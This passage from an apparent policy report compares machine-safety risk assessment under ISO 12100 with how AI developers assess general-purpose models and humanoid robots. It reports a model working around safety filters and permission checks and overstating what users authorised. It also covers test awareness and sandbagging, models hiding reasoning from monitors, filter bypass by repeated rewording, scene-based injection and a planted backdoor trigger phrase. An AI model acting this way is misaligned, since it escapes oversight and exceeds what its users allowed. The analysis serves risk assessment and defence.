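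If the model behaved perfectly in those 43% and normally in the rest, the audit would understate misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.8. But the score does not show whether suspicion made the model's choices better or worse. cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. An evaluator could measure both by running the same task with and without the clues that suggest a test, which would be more useful than another count of how often the model is suspicious.

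Capability tests are less vulnerable to test awareness than behavioural tests, because a model that knows it is being tested still has to solve the problem. They would fail if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, but the company's August risk report lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

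### Watching the model in use

If tests can't fully predict what a model will do, developers need to notice problems once people are using it. Many use a second AI model to monitor the first. The monitor reads the first model's actions, its written reasoning or both, and raises an alarm or blocks an action.

Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in this way while its own staff used it. The monitors caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined. It did so to finish the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. At 0.01%, ten million outputs would include a thousand such cases. The rate also leaves out any cases the monitors missed, so it is reassuring only if they catch most of them.

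Models are also becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected.

One of these properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI tested this by having models answer mathematics questions without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take about six. In such cases, there is no written reasoning for a monitor to read. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although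 they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5.1, and took the model's control over its written reasoning as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

These experiments measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

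## What robot makers and AI developers can take from each other's methods

Each of ISO 12100's five steps has a counterpart in how developers assess general-purpose AI models. Some counterparts serve much the same purpose as the original step, while others only occur at the same point in the sequence.

| Step | Machine under ISO 12100 | General-purpose AI model | How close the two are |
|---|---|---|---|
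| Determine the limits | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, people, space and time | A few severe risks, with no list of uses | Not close: one starts from uses and the other from disasters |
| Identify hazards | Search every human task and every malfunction | Write scenarios of who might cause harm and what help they lack | Fairly close, but the machinery search is more systematic |
| Estimate the risk | Severity and probability of harm | Test what the model can do, then judge what harm could follow | Not close: ability is only one part of risk |
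| Evaluate the risk | Judge whether the designer has reduced it enough | Compare the results with tiers set in advance | Fairly close |
| Reduce the risk | Safe design, then safeguards, then instructions | Training, filters, restricted access and terms of use | Close |

The methods of robot makers and AI developers match best in risk reduction. Terms of use that forbid weapons research are a form of information for use, and a filter that blocks such requests is a safeguard, though people can sometimes get around it. A model that never learned the dangerous skill is the closest to inherently safe design. A developer who followed ISO's order of preference would ask, before adding a filter, whether training could have left the skill out. Often it couldn't, because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher. But the question is still worth asking if people can download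 the model, because they can then run it without the filter.

Robot makers could copy AI developers' practice of setting thresholds before evaluation. ISO sets no numerical threshold, so a maker that tests first can find reasons to accept any result. For example, a maker could decide before testing that a robot may not share a room with people if it falls in more than one in 1,000 emergency stops. Showing that a robot meets this limit would take about 3,000 stops without a fall, compared with the 12 in the Siemens tests.

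### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot's body limits the harm that one robot can do directly. The example humanoid releases 530 J when it falls, lifts at most 10 kg and can hit only people within reach. A language model has no such limit, because the harm it causes depends on what other people and products do with its output. A page of advice that wouldn't help a million readers do harm may be all that one reader with a laboratory needs.

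The limit on the harm a robot can do is imperfect, since a robot that starts a fire can do far more damage than its own energy would suggest. Robots that share software can also fail together. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, stresses that hardware parts fail at random, while software fails systematically because of design flaws. A worn ankle joint makes one robot fall, but a faulty update could make 1,000 fall on the same morning. Performance levels limit the average rate of dangerous failures, which can be the same whether the falls happen together or over many years. A maker should therefore send each update to a few robots first, much as AI developers give a new model to a small group before releasing it widely.

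The integrator of an industrial robot can visit the factory, but a model's developer usually can't see the pharmacy or bank that uses its model. But the developer can sometimes learn more about how its product is used. Anthropic can summarise a million conversations with its model, though not with copies that run on other people's computers, while the maker of the box-stacking arm may never learn what its customers load onto it. A humanoid's maker could use the same technique to group owners' requests without staff reading any one family's instructions. Video from the home would need much stricter protection. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

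The biggest difference concerns crime, which a machine's assessor can mostly leave out and a model's assessor spends much of the time on. Criminals also make test results harder to interpret. Suppose a filter misses one wording in 1,000. Somebody who makes a single request has a 0.1% chance of getting past it, but somebody who tries 1,000 independent wordings has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

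People don't repeatedly try to injure themselves on a machine such as a baler, so an assessor can apply a failure rate from tests to ordinary use if the conditions are similar. For an AI model, a failure rate measured on ordinary requests can badly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

### Whether a general claim of safety means anything

Khlaaf argues that assessors cannot properly evaluate a general-purpose model until someone states where it will operate. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm its surroundings, so its safety depends on those surroundings. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city in the rain. Developers of general models state no such conditions, and the number of possible applications makes evaluating the models' safety "intractable".

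Aviation offers a precedent for assessing general AI models one use at a time. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf concludes that insisting on evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive. The developer or user should assess each intended use separately.

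Khlaaf adapts the operating domain used for self-driving cars to organise these assessments. The assessor describes each hazard by application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, any protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. For example, a system that looks for skin cancer may miss a tumour because it was trained on too few pictures of darker skin. The application is health, the problem lies in the training data and the relevant characteristic is race. An assessor who tested only the system's average accuracy could easily overlook this hazard.

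The method is weaker at estimating probability. Khlaaf's sample entry rates the skin cancer hazard as "critical" and "probable", but the paper leaves how to determine likelihood to later research. The maker of a humanoid could use the categories to identify hazards but would still need another way to estimate how often those hazards cause harm.

Trail of Bits, the security firm that published the paper, later argued to a US government agency that without legal standards, accountability practices can have a meaningful effect only when they assess claims that a developer has already specified. For example, a tester can check a company's promise that its robot will not carry hot liquids near children, but would have to decide what "safe for the home" means before testing that claim.

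The best reply to Khlaaf is that some people will ignore a declared domain. A developer's statement that its model is for office work won't stop somebody who wants to build a weapon with it, so assessing only office work would miss the most serious risk.

A developer can partly answer Khlaaf's argument by enforcing limits on the domain, as Anthropic does with its biology filters, but the rest of the domain remains open. The argument is therefore strongest against a broad claim that a model is safe. If a test with no stated use reveals a danger, the developer has still learned something important.

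### Testing abilities and worst cases

The argument for assessing a model without knowing its uses is that no customer can use it for something it can't do. The same is true of a robot's body. A humanoid whose motors can't lift more than 10 kg won't pick up an adult in any home, so the assessor can rule that out without knowing who lives there.

This reasoning works in only one direction, because a test that finds a model can help make a weapon does not show how many people will try, whether the model's help would be enough or who would stop them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". In ISO's vocabulary, a dangerous capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. A capability evaluation therefore covers much of hazard identification, even though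 developers use it at the stage where a machine's designer would estimate risk.

A developer may reasonably act on the hazard alone if the possible harm is extreme. The humanoid's assessor similarly assumes the least favourable exposure that the operating domain allows. This caution has few drawbacks while models lack the dangerous ability, because the developer has nothing to block. It has more now that Anthropic's leading models have reached the company's first tier for biological and chemical weapons. The company now needs to know how much each filter reduces the risk, which a capability score doesn't measure.

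### Borrowing risk models from other industries

Probabilistic risk assessment is the usual way to quantify the risk of rare disasters. Engineers break an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use to a study of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It works best when engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail. ISO 12100 also relies on knowing this in advance, which makes it hard to apply to a general-purpose robot.

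*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to relax this requirement. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors work through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the model to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the model. They then assign each risk to a band instead of giving it an exact probability. The backward search is like starting with a kitchen injury and asking how a robot might cause it.

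AI developers could also use STPA, a method that examines how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

The most detailed attempt to estimate the resulting risk concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated

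annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, the total more than doubles, to about $104 million.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, using past incidents, reports from security companies and government agencies, and advice from specialists. They also divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing passwords, and assumed the attacker had to succeed at every step. Under this assumption, a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of ten independent steps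 succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attacker succeeds about 35% of the time.

Murray and colleagues next connected these factors to test scores from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much an attacker would gain from an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For other scenarios, the researchers had language models stand in for the experts, and a human specialist checked the models' figures for implausible values.

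In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. No single factor explained the increase, and neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The estimates were higher still for a system that could solve every task in the tests. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these higher estimates may now be more relevant.

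The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. If each of the four factors could be twice or half its true value, the result could be 16 times too high or too low. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts tended to predict less damage than the humans did. The benchmarks also fit some scenarios poorly. For example, neither measures how well a model can deceive people, although deception is central to phishing.

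Jackson, Murray and colleagues also point out that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A model with five factors has ten pairs that may be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Nobody has enough data to estimate all these relationships well.

A developer can use even a rough risk model to see where a safeguard would help. For example, banning half of the attackers would halve the estimated damage if those banned did not switch to another AI model. The maker of the box-stacking arm used the same reasoning when it halved the number of jams to reduce the operator's exposure.

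The maker of a humanoid robot could adapt the formula to estimate burns. Suppose 1,000 robots each carry a hot pan 500 times a year, spill it once in every 1,000 trips, and have someone within range during one spill in 50. The fleet would burn about ten people a year. The maker can measure the spill rate in trials and collect the other figures from homes. It can then compare the benefit of a better grip with that of keeping people further away.

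Murray and colleagues subtract the damage that attackers would do without AI to find out how much AI adds, but robot makers should not copy this step. People who assess machines don't subtract the harm that would happen anyway, so the humanoid's maker can't deduct the burns that a family would have suffered while cooking for itself.

### Intended use in medicine

US law on medical devices has the same difficulty with general-purpose products. Software is a device if its maker intends it for certain medical purposes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then regulates it. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first of the four conditions for this exclusion, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the other three:

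1. The maker does not intend the software to process medical images or signals from certain diagnostic equipment.
2. It intends the software to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It intends the software to support or give recommendations to a healthcare provider.
4. It intends the provider to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, and not to rely mainly on the software.

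All four conditions depend on what the maker intends. The FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026, but the new text doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

A general chatbot can do the work of a medical device even if its developer disclaims any medical purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, simulated how a clinician might use two popular language models, neither of which had FDA authorisation for this purpose. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's guidance on decision support, then presented a range of clinical scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of advice a regulated device would give. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, this happened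 most often in simulated emergencies.

A failure of this instruction is particularly bad in an emergency, when a clinician has little time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. The study shows that a model may exceed its limits even when told to stay within them. It covers only two models, both at least two years old, so it does not show how often current ones would do the same. A humanoid's maker should expect that a written instruction telling the robot to avoid medicines may fail too.

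The 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* described this output as a violation of the FDA's requirements. The abstract of the published version calls it only "device-like". "Device-like" fits the law better, because whether a chatbot is a device depends on its developer's intention as well as on whether it gives medical advice.

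Developers can reveal a product's intended use through how they design and market it. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated device. Their argument is easier to make about a product with "Health" in its name than about an ordinary chatbot, even if people ask both the same questions.

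The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI. On 18 August it announced a discussion paper, which is neither draft nor final guidance (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The agency would set its requirements according to how much the output matters to a patient's care and how independently the device acts (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*).

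A robot maker could use the same two scales, independence and danger, to decide which skills to release. Folding laundry unsupervised rates high on independence but low on danger. Handing out a patient's pills unsupervised rates high on both, so the maker should demand far more evidence before enabling it.

The FDA also proposes to assess a device's competence, first with benchmarks and then in clinical conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as taking inspiration from "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". This idea is promising for products with many uses, because doctors also do many kinds of work and are licensed without a list of every patient they will treat.

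However, a licence works partly because examiners know a lot about how people learn. A doctor who can explain a difficult diagnosis can almost certainly also read a thermometer. The language models in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests named injuries correctly from text but did much worse with video, so examiners can't assume that an AI system's abilities come in the same combinations as a person's. Doctors also work within a specialty and can refer patients elsewhere. A competence test for a robot would need to cover a similarly limited range of work and check that the robot stops when a task is beyond it.

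The proposal has attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to exclude any tool that falls outside the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). General chatbots could then remain unregulated even where doctors rely on them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them. A shop owner who uses a humanoid robot could make the same argument for holding its maker responsible for the safety of its balance controller.

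*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that the general capabilities of language models conflict with the EU's established approach to managing medical device risks, even after a company has adapted a model to a medical task. Giving a general model a specific job therefore makes its risks easier to assess but doesn't remove all its other capabilities.

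### A robot that runs on a general-purpose model

A humanoid controlled by a general-purpose AI model has the problems of both a machine and a chatbot. It can fall on people, and attackers can manipulate it. Perlo and colleagues warn that somebody could arrange a physical scene so that the robot's model interprets it as a dangerous instruction. A filter that checks only the owner's words would miss such an instruction.

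Some weaknesses may be in the model before the robot's maker buys it. Sinha and colleagues describe how an attacker could plant text in training data so that a harmless phrase, such as "for testing only", switches off a model's safety behaviour. If a tester made three hundred dangerous requests without using the phrase, the robot could correctly refuse them all and still have this weakness. The robot's maker would struggle to find it in other ways too, because roboticists often can't see all the data behind the models they build on.

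Medicine may offer a way to share such information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that many medical products also use models from other companies, and that those companies vary in how much they disclose. The FDA's discussion paper covers a "master file" for foundation models. Suppliers already use master files to give the agency confidential information, which a device maker can cite in its own application without seeing it. A model developer could give a notified body details of its training data and safety tests in the same way. The robot's maker would still have to test the complete robot, since the file would not cover the robot's weight, its hands or the people around it.

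A robot's maker and the developer of its AI model could leave a gap between their risk assessments. The developer concentrates on large-scale dangers, while the maker tests for falls and collisions and may assume that the developer has dealt with harmful requests. In that case, neither has checked whether the robot would put a grandmother's walking frame in a cupboard if asked. A chatbot's reply to that request would be harmless, but a robot that carried it out could endanger her.

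The maker can find many of these cases by testing the robot as developers test a model that does not refuse. It would switch off the robot's refusals, in simulation or among dummies, and give the robot the worst requests that testers can devise. If the robot can then pin a dummy against a wall, its arms are too strong for the maker to rely on refusals alone.
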